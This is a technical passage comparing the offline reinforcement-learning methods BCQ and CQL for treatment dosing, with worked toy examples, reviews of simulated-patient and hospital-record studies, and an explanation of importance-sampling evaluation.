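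### CQL on the example

Let y(a) be the mean score of dose a, β(a) its share of the records, and p(a) its probability under the softmax of the Q-values:

p(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ_b exp Q(b)

Leaving out a constant for the spread of individual scores, the CQL loss in this state is

α · [ log Σₐ exp Q(a) − Σₐ β(a) Q(a) ] + ½ · Σₐ β(a) · ( Q(a) − y(a) )²

The derivative of the log-sum-exp with respect to Q(a) is p(a). At the minimum, the derivative of the whole loss is zero:

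α · [ p(a) − β(a) ] + β(a) · [ Q(a) − y(a) ] = 0

For a recorded dose, dividing by β(a) and rearranging gives

Q(a) = y(a) − α · [ p(a) / β(a) − 1 ]

This is the table formula that Kumar and colleagues derive, with the softmax as the distribution that the penalty lowers.

For D, β is zero, so the derivative is α · p(D), which is always positive. Every update therefore lowers Q(D), though by less as p(D) shrinks. With α = 0.03 and a learning rate of 0.1, Q(D) takes about 600 updates on the full set of records to fall from 1.30 to below the Q-value of the best recorded dose. If training stops before then, the policy still chooses D.

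Once p(D) is close to zero, only the three recorded doses matter. The formula has Q-values on both sides because p(a) depends on all of them, but a few iterations solve it for the settings below. At α = 0.03, for example, the softmax probabilities are about 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30. The ratio p/β for dose C is 0.30 / 0.02, or about 15, so its Q-value is 1.00 − 0.03 × (15 − 1) = 0.58.

| α | Q(A) | Q(B) | Q(C) | Chosen dose | Target for the window before |
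|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.83 | C | 0.83 |
| 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.58 | B | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.07 | A | 0.74 |

BCQ either excludes C or keeps its score of 1.00, whereas CQL lowers the score gradually. At α = 0.01, CQL still chooses C, but the target for the previous window is 0.83, compared with 0.99 under BCQ. The two patients still determine the recommended dose, but they inflate earlier estimates less.

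### One setting decides the dose

Each method can recommend any of the three recorded doses, depending on τ for BCQ and α for CQL. BCQ picks C if τ is below 0.025, B if it is at least 0.025 but below 0.225, and A if it is 0.225 or higher. CQL picks C if α is below about 0.013, B if it is between that and about 0.062, and A if it is higher. τ = 0.3, which Fujimoto and colleagues used on Atari, would give A. So would α = 0.5, the lowest fixed value that Kumar and colleagues used on Atari, although the returns in those games are on a different scale.

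*Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the effect of α by comparing the average Q-values of the recorded actions and the policy's actions. In the example, the average over the recorded doses is 0.724 at every α, while the average under the softmax falls from 0.78 at α = 0.01 to 0.70 at 0.03 and 0.58 at 0.1. The change comes entirely from the lower values of doses that the softmax favours more than clinicians did.

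Prediction error doesn't show which τ or α is best. BCQ's Q-values for the recorded doses are the same at every τ, so they fit the 100 scores equally well whichever dose the policy chooses. CQL fits the scores best at α = 0, where the penalty disappears and D has the highest Q-value, so tuning α to minimise this error would produce plain Q-learning.

### Proportions instead of counts

If the dataset grew to 100,000 records with the same proportions and mean scores, C would have 2,000 records instead of two, but every ratio in the BCQ rule and the CQL formula would stay the same. With τ and α fixed, both methods would recommend the same doses as before.

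The evidence for C is much stronger in the larger dataset, though. Suppose C is really no better than A, because 70 percent of patients who receive it score 1 and the rest score 0. The probability that two patients would both score 1 is 49 percent, while the probability that 2,000 patients would all score 1 is about 1 in 10³¹⁰. The evidence for B is also weak in the small dataset. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, B's lead of 0.10 over A has a standard error of about 0.08, so it could easily be chance. With 100,000 records, the standard error falls to about 0.0025.

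Brandfonbrener and colleagues say that neither BCQ nor CQL explicitly estimates uncertainty. They contrast CQL's ratio, π(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1, with the usual measure of uncertainty for a table, c/√n, where n is the number of records of a dose in that state and c is a constant. With c = 0.5, subtracting this measure from each mean score in the small dataset gives 0.64 for A, 0.68 for B and 0.65 for C, so the policy chooses B. In the large dataset, the penalty on C shrinks from 0.35 to 0.01, and the policy chooses C.

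Another method, SPIBB, uses counts to decide when to copy the clinicians. It comes from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017), where "bootstrapping" means falling back on the recorded policy. An action with fewer than N∧ records in a state keeps the probability it had under that policy, and the best of the other actions gets all the remaining probability. If N∧ is 10, the new policy gives C to 2 percent of patients, as clinicians did, and B to the other 98 percent. If N∧ is 20, B also has too few records, so the policy copies the clinicians. In the large dataset, the policy gives C to everyone at either setting.

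| Rule | Policy with 100 records | Policy with 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ, τ = 0.1 | B | B |
| CQL, α = 0.03 | B | B |
| Mean score minus 0.5/√n | B | C |
| SPIBB, N∧ = 10 | B for 98%, C for 2% | C |

SPIBB is awkward in medicine because the policy would still give C to 2 percent of patients even if both patients on C had done badly. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can reduce the probability of an action with few records but not increase it, so it could stop giving C. The safety proof doesn't cover this variant, but in their experiments it was even safer than the original and usually performed better.

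Counting also requires choosing the threshold N∧. Laroche and colleagues give a formula for how many records of every state-action pair are needed to make an unrestricted policy safe. For a table with 750 states and 25 actions, returns of up to 100, a discount of 0.99, a tolerated loss of 10 points and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 4 billion records of each pair. In practice they choose a much smaller N∧ by experiment. With continuous states, the counts have to be estimated. Fujimoto and colleagues left the neural-network version of SPIBB out of their Atari benchmark partly because estimating counts would have required many design choices.

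Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a version of SPIBB that estimates how unfamiliar a state is from how much a group of networks disagree. It clearly beat BCQ and CQL on a simple pole-balancing task, where those estimates were better, and did at least about as well as its competitors on other tasks. They argue that poor uncertainty estimates do less harm in SPIBB than in a method that penalizes uncertainty, because SPIBB can always fall back on the recorded policy, while a stronger penalty may steer the policy towards an action whose uncertainty the networks have underestimated.

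CQL can also take counts into account. In the variant of Kumar and colleagues that divides the penalty by the number of records of an action, the formula for this example becomes

Q(a) = y(a) − α · [ p(a) − β(a) ] / n(a)

Since n(a) equals β(a) times the number of records in the state, this is the same as dividing α by that number. An α of 3 in the variant acts like 0.03 with 100 records and like 0.00003 with 100,000, so the choice moves from B to C. Kumar and colleagues adjusted α similarly by hand, using a smaller value for their larger Atari datasets. Adjusting a single α to the size of the whole dataset doesn't help with a rarely visited state in a large dataset, because the same α applies in every state.

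### What the lower bound covers

At α = 0.1, CQL chooses A and values it at 0.75, above its observed mean of 0.70. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the lower bound applies to Q-values averaged over a policy, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes.

In this example, that policy is the softmax, which gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.41, 0.38 and 0.21. Its average Q-value is 0.58, well below the 0.80 it would earn if the observed means were the true ones. But the final policy gives A to everyone, and its estimate of 0.75 is higher than the 0.70 it would earn. A doctor who read that estimate as a cautious forecast for the recommended dose would be misled, even with a perfectly fitted table and no sampling error.

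The simpler form of the penalty avoids this. It leaves out the term that raises the Q-values of the recorded doses, so its formula lacks the −1 inside the brackets. The softmax doesn't change when every Q-value falls by the same amount, so the simpler form gives the same Q-values as before, minus α. At α = 0.1 they are 0.65 for A, 0.59 for B and −0.03 for C. All three are now below the observed means, and the policy still chooses A. Within this one state, the extra term changes the Q-values but not the dose the policy recommends.

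The difference of α builds up over several windows, and records vary in length, so the two forms can lead to different policies. In Kumar and colleagues' neural-network experiments, dropping the term reduced the average return on Hopper's medium dataset from 1,866 to 1,028 and on its mixed dataset from 1,563 to 865. Dropping it made almost no difference on the medium and expert mixture.

### The two mechanisms side by side

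| | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| What it constrains | The doses that the policy and the target can use | The Q-values of all doses |
| What it needs | A model of clinicians' choices and a threshold τ | A penalty weight α that suits the reward scale and the amount of data |
| What it does to a rare dose | Excludes it or accepts its Q-value in full | Lowers its Q-value if the softmax favours it more than clinicians did |
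| Risk of too little caution | A few lucky outcomes, or an error in the behaviour model, can decide the dose | An unsupported dose can keep the highest value if α is too small or training stops early |
| Risk of too much caution | It can exclude a good dose that has thousands of records | It can undervalue a good dose that has thousands of records |
| Risk in reading the Q-values | Excluded doses can keep impossible values | The chosen dose can have a value above its observed mean |

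## Comparisons in simulated patients and hospital records

On the invented dataset of 100 records, BCQ and CQL could each recommend any of the three recorded doses, depending on τ or α. Only experiments can show which method leads to better treatment, and researchers have published very few that compare the two directly. Two studies of insulin dosing and one of vasopressor dosing test BCQ and CQL on the same task. Most other studies compare one of them with ordinary deep Q-learning or with a modified version of the same method.

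Simulators give the clearest results because researchers can use a learned policy to treat simulated patients and count how many recover. With hospital records, nobody knows how the patients would have fared under the new policy.

### CQL on eight simulated diseases

*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) simulates patients who receive a series of treatments. It generates invented diseases, each with 16 hidden states and 16 possible treatments. The policy chooses each treatment based on eight noisy symptom scores, the patient's earlier symptoms and the last treatment. Most treatments can cure patients in only one or two of the hidden states, but in those states they work at least 80 percent of the time.

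An episode ends when the patient recovers, has an adverse event or has received eight treatments. Recovery adds 100 points and an adverse event subtracts 100. Any other step subtracts up to 12.5 points, depending on the price of the treatment and how severe the symptoms are.

Hargrave and colleagues generated training data by simulating a randomised trial, with 131,072 patients for each of eight diseases. Patients were eight times as likely to receive the treatment with the best average effect as the one with the worst. The researchers trained each method four times per disease and then tested every policy on 1,000 new patients.

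The learned policies were compared with a simulated clinician who knows how well each treatment works on average and switches when one fails. The clinician also avoids treatments that would worsen an already severe symptom, but does not try to work out which hidden state the patient is in. The table also includes TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that adds behaviour cloning to the actor's training.

| Policy | Mean return | Patients who recovered | Adverse events per 10,000 patients |
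|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 78.0 | 95% | 20 |
| DQN | 75.2 | 94% | 25 |
| IQL | 72.5 | 91% | 22 |
| TD3+BC | 52.3 | 80% | 31 |
| Simulated clinician | 39.3 | 72% | 31 |
| Behaviour cloning | 18.5 | 59% | 45 |
| Random choice | −0.1 | 47% | 55 |
| Best immediate choice, knowing the hidden state | 95.2 | 100% | 2 |

CQL had a higher average return than DQN on all eight diseases, by 1.8 to 4.1 points. The difference in adverse events is less certain, because repeated runs of the same method typically varied by 8 to 10 events. Both methods far outperformed the simulated clinician, but it is a weak baseline because, unlike real doctors, it does not try to diagnose its patients.

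DQN did well here without any protection against unsupported actions. The randomised data included every treatment in large numbers, so few actions were unsupported. BCQ might have done well for the same reason, but Hargrave and colleagues did not test it.

Another reason is the discount. Hargrave and colleagues tried discounts of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for CQL, and 0 worked best. At 0, the target is just the next reward, so there is no bootstrapping. The best CQL policy picks treatments by their predicted immediate reward, which works because almost every hidden state has a treatment that is likely to cure it at once. DQN did best at 0.1, the lowest discount tried for it, so only a tenth of any error in the next state's value carried into the target. The sepsis task uses a discount of 0.99, so errors can spread much further. EpiCare therefore provides little evidence about how well CQL controls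 that spread.

CQL could also use a discount of 0 while DQN could not, which may account for part of its small lead. The best α was 1, the highest value tried, so a stronger penalty might have done better. Hargrave and colleagues chose when to stop training based on performance in the simulator, which is impossible for a policy learned from hospital records.

### Smaller datasets and less varied records

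Real trials of this kind are much smaller. The largest one Hargrave and colleagues cite had 2,876 patients, so they retrained the four best methods on smaller samples, including one of 2,048 patients with the first disease.

| Policy on the first disease | Return with 131,072 patients | Return with 2,048 patients |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 79.4 | 38.1 |
| DQN | 77.0 | 52.9 |
| IQL | 76.5 | 25.5 |
| TD3+BC | 71.3 | 15.4 |
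| Simulated clinician | 47.8 | 47.8 |

With 2,048 patients, DQN still beat the simulated clinician by about 5 points, but CQL scored almost 10 points below the clinician. With fewer than 256 patients, DQN did worse than random choice. Hargrave and colleagues conclude that the advantage over standard care does not extend to the small and moderate datasets typical of medicine.

CQL's penalty is meant for sparse data, but even the smaller sample covered all 16 treatments because the trial was randomised, so the penalty may have done more harm than good. Settings that suited the full dataset may also have been poorly suited to the smaller one. Hargrave and colleagues found that the best length of training for IQL grew almost in proportion to the number of patients.

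The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 patients, which is between those two sample sizes, but its patients had longer records and their doctors had not chosen treatments at random. Hargrave and colleagues examined the effect of less varied data by training the methods on patients treated by the simulated clinician, and on patients treated by a DQN that had learned by trial and error. These results also come from the first disease only.

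| Method | Data from the randomised trial | Data from the simulated clinician | Data from the online DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 79.4 | 54.3 | 63.9 |
| DQN | 77.0 | −59.6 | −32.6 |
| IQL | 76.5 | 42.6 | 68.7 |
| TD3+BC | 71.3 | 49.5 | 9.6 |
| Behaviour cloning | 24.4 | 41.5 | 66.7 |

When DQN learned from the simulated clinician's patients, its return dropped to −59.6, far below the 8.3 of random choice. CQL scored 54.3, about 6 points above the clinician it had learned from. This is the clearest evidence from simulated patients that CQL's penalty can prevent a serious failure. TD3+BC was the only other method to beat the clinician, by less than 2 points.

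If DQN used the same low discount as before, very little error could have spread between steps. It probably failed because the clinician's records contained few alternatives to the usual treatments, so the network overestimated the value of some alternatives and the policy chose them. Extrapolation error can therefore do great harm even without much bootstrapping. Testing BCQ here would also have been informative, because its threshold is designed to exclude such choices.

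Cloning and IQL both scored higher than CQL on the online DQN's data, which fits the earlier finding that cloning is hard to beat when the recorded decisions are good.

Hargrave and colleagues also made the simulator harder by letting patients in the same hidden state respond differently to treatment, and CQL's average return fell from about 78 to 60.5. They stress that EpiCare represents a class of problems rather than any particular disease, so none of these scores predicts how a policy would do on a real ward.

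### BCQ and CQL in simulated diabetes

Among the studies discussed here, the only two direct comparisons of BCQ and CQL in simulated patients involve insulin dosing. People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin to control their blood glucose. Some wear a glucose sensor that sends readings to a controller, which adjusts an insulin pump. The main measure of success is time in range, the percentage of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The usual target for adults is more than 70 percent of the time in range and less than 4 percent below 70 mg/dL, because low glucose is a more immediate danger than high glucose.

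*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) used a simulator with 30 virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. The policy set the background insulin dose every three minutes, while a standard formula calculated the extra insulin for meals. Its state was nine glucose readings from the past four hours and estimates of how much insulin and carbohydrate were still active. The reward was the negative of a clinical risk score that penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose.

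The training data came from a PID controller, a common type that responds to how far glucose is from its target, how that gap has accumulated, and how fast glucose is changing. Emerson and colleagues tuned the controller for each patient, then added noise to its doses to make the data more varied. Each policy learned from 100,000 steps, or about 208 days, of one patient's data. They trained every method with three random seeds and tested it over ten simulated days, with three test runs per seed.

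They left the methods' settings at their original values, because tuning them on a real person could be dangerous. This is realistic, but it may put CQL at a disadvantage, since the right α depends on the scale of the rewards.

Beolet, Adenis and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control*, used real records instead. They work at Diabeloop, whose artificial pancreas is worn by more than 10,000 patients. Their dataset contained 6.9 million five-minute steps from 100 of those patients, chosen at random. The policy could set an insulin rate between 0 and 10 units per hour. As in the other study, a separate formula handled announced meals. In this study, a safety rule also stopped all insulin when it predicted low glucose.

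Beolet and colleagues tuned each method and tested the resulting policies on simulated patients. The table shows both studies' results as percentages of time.

| Policy | In range, Emerson and colleagues | Below range, Emerson and colleagues | In range, Beolet and colleagues | Below range, Beolet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 65.8 | 1.0 | 70.4 | 3.9 |
| CQL | 56.2 | 0.1 | 57.8 | 9.9 |
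| TD3+BC | 65.3 | 0.2 | 74.4 | 2.7 |
| Existing controller | 61.6 | 0.4 | 69.9 | 3.6 |

BCQ kept glucose in range for more of the time than CQL in both studies, by 9.6 and 12.6 percentage points. The difference in the first study is about 2.3 hours a day. CQL also did worse than the existing controller on this measure in both studies, even after Beolet and colleagues had tuned CQL.

CQL's effect on low glucose differed between two studies. In Emerson and colleagues' study, glucose almost never fell too low under CQL, but it was too high about 44 percent of the time. In Beolet and colleagues' study, CQL produced the most low glucose of any method, almost two and a half hours a day, and also the most high glucose. "Conservative" in CQL refers to its value estimates, and a policy with low value estimates can still give dangerous doses.

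BCQ beat the controller in the first study but more than doubled the time below range. In the second, it led the controller by only half a percentage point, while individual patients' results had a standard deviation of nearly 8 points. TD3+BC was close to BCQ in the first study and ahead of it in the second, so neither was clearly better.

The breakdown by age in Emerson and colleagues' study complicates the ranking further.

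| Time in range (%) | Adults | Adolescents | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 72.6 | 64.9 | 56.9 |
| CQL | 62.5 | 56.1 | 44.2 |
| TD3+BC | 70.0 | 62.0 | 60.1 |
| PID controller | 65.8 | 60.6 | 54.2 |

BCQ performed best for adults and adolescents, and TD3+BC performed best for children, whose glucose is harder to control. BCQ kept children's glucose in range for longer than the PID controller did, but its risk score for them was worse.

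The published risk scores are inconsistent. Over all 30 patients, CQL's average total reward of −45,259 is better than the controller's −49,077, but CQL does worse than the controller in each of the three ten-patient age groups that make up the 30. The overall and age-group figures can't come from the same runs, so the claim that CQL lowered overall risk is doubtful. Time in range also differs slightly between the two sets of figures, but in both it is higher for BCQ than for the controller and lower for CQL.

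It is unclear why CQL did so badly. Sampling noise in the log-sum-exp is an unlikely cause, because the action is a single insulin rate and a handful of random values covers its range. An unsuitable α or trouble training the actor is more plausible, but only α could affect the version for 25 sepsis doses. BCQ's result is no easier to apply to sepsis dosing, because these studies used its generative model instead of the threshold τ.

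### What the diabetes simulators can show

A policy trained only on real records can't learn to exploit a simulator's errors. But Beolet and colleagues still measured performance in simulation, where the patients differed from the real ones. Under the existing system, real patients spent 1.3 percent of the time with glucose below range, while simulated patients spent 3.6 percent, possibly because real people eat when they feel their glucose dropping. Beolet and colleagues describe success in a simulator as necessary but not sufficient.

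They also criticise the artificial noise in Emerson and colleagues' data, because records from commercial systems do not contain such deliberate exploration. Their own data varied naturally because patients changed 1.4 percent of the meal doses the system suggested, and some adjusted its settings. They suspect that these changes helped the offline methods, but did not test the methods without them.

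In Emerson and colleagues' study, an online method that learned by trial and error did much worse than the offline ones. In 13.3 percent of its test runs, glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL, both far outside the safe range. This never happened with the offline methods. Other researchers had reported better results for similar online methods, but Emerson and colleagues point out that those researchers kept the version that performed best during training. Emerson's team used the final version because, they argue, a system in real use would keep learning.

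Further tests covered only TD3+BC. It needed about 100 days of data to beat the PID controller. When it learned from the 20th-best PID setting tried, it improved on that controller, but its time in range was 13.2 percentage points lower than when it learned from the best one. An offline method can therefore correct some faults in its data and still depend heavily on the data's quality.

Emerson and colleagues also describe an earlier test by Fox of BCQ and BEAR on a single simulated adult. Both learned competent policies, but a method trained by trial and error in an imperfect simulator did better. Online learning failed in Emerson and colleagues' own study, and this conflict suggests that how researchers train and select the online method matters a great deal.

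*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) provides a sepsis simulator built from real intensive-care data. It represents treatment as a table of states, actions and transition probabilities, so researchers can measure any policy's true return within it. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to draw conclusions about medical practice. It would be a good place to compare BCQ and CQL, but published results for both methods on it are hard to find. Nie and colleagues also used simulated sepsis patients, but they tested BCQ without CQL.

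### BCQ and CQL on vasopressor records

Researchers working with hospital records usually estimate a new policy's value from the treatments that clinicians gave. Hargrave and colleagues checked several such estimates against true returns in EpiCare and found that they can be badly wrong. Researchers can more easily establish what a policy recommends and how often it agrees with clinicians, but agreement doesn't show that patients would do better.

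*Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* (Chun, 2026), a UCLA master's thesis, compared behaviour cloning, CQL and BCQ on MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III. A master's thesis calls for more caution than a study that other groups have checked or repeated, but the dataset is large, with 54,551 adults' first intensive-care stays divided into about 5.6 million hourly steps. The patients had all kinds of conditions, not just sepsis, and 18 percent of the stays included a vasopressor.

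Each policy chose among several vasopressor dose ranges. The reward depended on short-term stability, mainly adequate mean arterial pressure, and not on survival. Chun then calculated each policy's average dose category, with higher numbers for larger doses, and the spread of its choices, measured as entropy.

| Policy | Average dose category | Spread of choices | Support in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
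| Clinicians | 0.76 | 1.15 | 0.72 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.77 | 1.16 | 0.72 |
| CQL | 0.76 | 1.15 | 0.72 |
| BCQ | 2.10 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

All three learned policies gave more vasopressor when blood pressure was low and less when it was high. CQL's average doses were almost the same as the clinicians'. BCQ's average dose category was nearly three times as high, and its choices varied less.

Chun describes BCQ's departures from the clinicians' decisions as systematic and conservative, but the figures don't fit that description well. A method that restricts itself to common actions should not have the lowest support in the data, and larger doses of a powerful drug are not obviously cautious.

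Unfinished training is a likely explanation for BCQ's unusual doses, which may not reflect the method itself. CQL and the clone each trained for 100,000 steps, but BCQ trained for only 10,000. At 256 records per training step, BCQ drew 2.56 million records, fewer than half the number of hourly steps in the full dataset. BCQ also used a different random seed, and each method appears to have been run with only one.

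Two methods of estimating the policies' values both put CQL ahead of BCQ. Training a new Q-network to evaluate each policy gave −98.0 for cloning, −97.7 for CQL and −107.0 for BCQ. Reweighting the recorded patients gave −0.01 for CQL and −0.94 for BCQ. The two figures for CQL differ so much that they must be on different scales or at least one of them must be wrong. Chun reports that the uncertainty ranges overlapped and considers neither estimate sufficient to choose the best policy.

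Even with equal training, testing each method at a single setting could not show which is better, because raising τ in BCQ or α in CQL makes the policy imitate the clinicians more closely. A fairer test would vary both settings and compare policies that depart from the clinicians by the same amount. Chun used α = 1 throughout, so CQL's close match to the clinicians could mean that the clinicians already chose well for this reward, or that the penalty left the policy little freedom to improve on their choices.

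### CQL against deep Q-learning

Researchers have compared CQL with ordinary deep Q-learning more often than with BCQ. Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues (2022), in *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies*, found that CQL's sepsis policy was closer to the doctors' choices than deep Q-learning's. This shows that the penalty had its intended effect. However, CQL's loss includes a behaviour-cloning term, so agreement should increase somewhat whether or not the policy is better for patients.

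*Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) compared CQL with Double DQN on records of type 2 diabetes and sepsis. CQL's recommendations agreed more with clinical practice than Double DQN's did, and their estimated outcomes were better than those of either Double DQN or the clinicians. CQL kept its advantage over Double DQN when a rule enforced safety guidelines whenever the policy acted.

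Nambiar and colleagues were concerned that CQL might be too conservative. Doctors often choose a less effective treatment because of limited time, patients' preferences or conflicting evidence, and such choices can outnumber the better ones. The researchers argue that lowering α may not be enough to correct a severe imbalance, so they changed the mix of training records instead.

Their method first multiplies σ, the average number of records per action, by a setting K. It can then remove records from actions that have more than Kσ, draw some records more than once for actions that have fewer, or do both, so that each adjusted action has Kσ records. Because it samples within each action, patients who received a given dose in a given state still have the same mix of outcomes, apart from random variation.

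Let w_a be the share of action a in the new dataset divided by its share in the old one. The new share of an action within a particular state is then

β_new(a | s) = w_a · β(a | s) / Σ_b w_b · β(b | s)

where β is its original share. Nambiar and colleagues leave out the denominator, but without it the shares need not add up to 1. This matters for severely ill patients. If clinicians used only two doses in some state and both are equally rare in the whole dataset, they have the same w, and resampling does not change their shares in that state.

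When resampling raises an action's share of the training data, CQL penalizes that action less and gives its recorded outcomes more weight. Resampling cannot copy doses that have no records, so CQL still lowers their values. Nambiar and colleagues report that resampling substantially improved estimated outcomes over plain CQL in both tasks, while agreement with clinical practice stayed high.

The invented dataset with 80 records of dose A, 18 of B and 2 of C shows the risk. If resampling gives all three doses equal shares, each of the two C records appears about 17 times, and together they make up a third of the data. CQL at α = 0.03 then chooses C instead of B, valuing it at about 0.99. At α = 0.1 it chooses C instead of A, with a value of about 0.98.

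If C had 2,000 records out of 100,000, the same change would be a sensible correction. Resampling helps when a dose makes up a small share of the data but still has plenty of records, and does harm when the dose has hardly any. Requiring a minimum number of records for each dose and type of patient would separate the two cases, similar to SPIBB's count threshold. Zhang and colleagues' method of rebalancing clusters, tested on simulated robots, carries the same risk for its smallest clusters.

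Both sets of hospital results also depend on the choice of comparator. Double DQN has no protection against unsupported actions, so beating it shows that some protection is useful, but not that CQL's penalty protects better than BCQ's threshold.

### Standard and factored BCQ

Research on BCQ in hospital records has concentrated on improving the method. Tang and colleagues applied BCQ to the sepsis task with 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Standard BCQ almost never recommended more than 500 mL of fluid in a 4-hour window, with or without a vasopressor, although clinicians gave such volumes more often. Volumes of 500 mL or more make up 15 of the 25 combinations, so the policy almost entirely excluded more than half of its options.

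BCQ's threshold can produce this pattern because it excludes larger volumes wherever low fluid without a vasopressor is by far the most common treatment. A cloned policy that always picks the most common dose would narrow its choices similarly, so the pattern is not evidence that small volumes are better for patients.

Tang and colleagues' remedy was to split the Q-value into one part for the fluid and another for the vasopressor:

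Q(s, a) = q_fluid(s, fluid level) + q_vaso(s, vasopressor level)

The network then needs 10 outputs instead of 25. It estimates the effect of each fluid level from every patient who received it, whatever their vasopressor dose. For example, it can estimate the value of two litres of fluid with a low vasopressor dose using data from patients who had two litres with no vasopressor and patients who had the low dose with less fluid. Both the factored version and clinicians chose more than 500 mL of fluid more often than standard BCQ did.

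The formula assumes that the two effects add up. Suppose that for some patient a large fluid volume raises the chance of survival by 6 percentage points and a high vasopressor dose also raises it by 6, but the two together raise it by only 4. A factored network with correct estimates of the separate effects will predict a gain of 12 points and select the combination, although either treatment alone is better. The factored method therefore reduces random error but introduces some systematic error. This is a good tradeoff where drugs act fairly independently and combined doses are rare. Fluids and vasopressors both affect blood pressure, so researchers can't assume that they act independently.

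*Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics* keeps the usual networks for complete actions, which allows for interactions, but where few patients received a combination, the data still can't show how its parts interact. Both studies compare only versions of BCQ, so they can't show how a factored BCQ would perform against CQL. The additive formula isn't specific to BCQ, so a researcher could use the same network in CQL and compare the two methods fairly.

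### Methods chosen without a direct test

Applied researchers often choose an offline method on general grounds. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) describes an insulin controller that patients can adjust to their own preferences. It uses TD3+BC, and the stated reasons are that this method learns from relatively little data and has few settings to tune. Its actor is trained to maximise

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − ( π(s) − a )²

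where π(s) is the insulin dose that the policy chooses and a is the recorded dose. The first term rewards a high Q-value and the second penalises distance from the recorded dose, with λ setting the balance. The controller first learns from a reward that emphasises safety. It then learns from the patient's feedback, and in this second stage the penalty measures the distance from the earlier, safer policy instead of the recorded dose.

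Both reasons make sense for insulin, and the two diabetes comparisons support the choice. The same reasons would be weaker for a task with a short list of treatments. In EpiCare, which has 16 treatments, TD3+BC scored well below both CQL and plain DQN. TD3+BC relies on an actor, which helps choose from a continuous range of doses but is unnecessary when a computer can compare every option.

Papers that introduce new methods do not always include BCQ and CQL in their comparisons either. In *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) test their approach on MIMIC-III against three other methods, none of which is BCQ or CQL. Their approach learns to predict rewards and patients' next states, then estimates Q-values from those predictions. Such a result can show an improvement over the three methods tested, but it does not help a hospital team choose between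 BCQ and CQL for the same records.

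## Estimating a policy's value from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's value from records of what clinicians did. A hospital team needs it both to judge the finished policy and to choose among candidates, because every combination of τ, α and training length gives a different policy. The main methods either reweight the recorded patients or train a new model to predict what the policy would achieve.

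### Reweighting recorded patients

Importance sampling uses only real outcomes but counts some patients more than others. A patient counts for more if the new policy would have been more likely than the clinicians to give the same doses. In each window, the ratio of the two probabilities is

ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_β(aₜ | sₜ)

where π is the new policy and π_β is the behaviour policy. The patient's weight w is the product of these ratios over all windows. If clinicians had a 40 percent chance of giving a dose and the new policy has an 80 percent chance, the ratio is 2, and three such windows give a weight of 8.

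For n patients with returns Gᵢ and weights wᵢ, the ordinary estimate is

V = (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ

and weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead:

V = Σᵢ wᵢ Gᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The ordinary estimate is correct on average if the behaviour policy's probabilities are exact and clinicians sometimes gave every dose the new policy might give. But a few very large weights can push it far outside the range of possible returns. The weighted estimate stays within that range because it is a weighted average of observed returns. It is biased in small samples, but less so as the data grow, and the bias eventually disappears. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the weighted form because it tends to be more stable. The bias is easiest to see with a single patient, where the weight cancels and, as Nie and colleagues point out, the estimate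 is that patient's return, whatever policy is being tested.

Per-decision importance sampling makes use of the fact that a later dose can't affect an earlier reward. It weights each reward only by the ratios up to that window:

V = (1/n) · Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ · (ρ₀ · ρ₁ · … · ρₜ) · rₜ

where the ratios and rewards are those of patient i. A weighted form divides each window's total by the sum of that window's weights. This reduces noise when the policy earns rewards along the way, for example for a falling SOFA score. If the only reward is for survival at the end, that reward still needs every ratio, and the per-decision estimate is the same as the ordinary one.

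All these methods need the behaviour policy's probabilities, which researchers have to estimate from the records. Small errors in these estimates multiply across a patient's time windows. If the estimated probability of the recorded dose is 0.72 in each of 18 windows and the true probability is 0.80, the patient's weight is 6.7 times too large. The weighted form cancels an error that is the same for every patient, but not one that differs between patients.

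### How few patients remain

BCQ and the Q-learning version of CQL each recommend a single dose in every state. If a patient received a different dose in any window, the ratio for that window is zero, and so is the patient's weight. The estimate therefore depends only on patients whose doses matched the new policy's recommendations in every window.

The sepsis cohort of Luo and colleagues covers the period from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, or 18 four-hour windows. Suppose 10,000 patients all have 18 windows, and the policy agrees with the clinician in each window with the same probability p, independently of the other windows. The expected number of patients whose treatment matches the policy in every window is then 10,000 · p¹⁸.

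| Agreement in each window | Patients who match in all 18 windows |
|---|---|
| 95% | 3,972 |
| 90% | 1,501 |
| 80% | 180 |
| 57% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.04 |

The 57 percent row uses the rate at which Tang and colleagues found that clinicians agree with one another. At 50 percent agreement, a hospital would need about 260,000 patients to expect one match. Agreement isn't independent from window to window. A stable patient may get the same small dose all day and match throughout, while a patient with a complicated illness almost never will. The real number of matches may therefore be higher than in the table, but they would include few of the patients whose treatment is hardest to choose.

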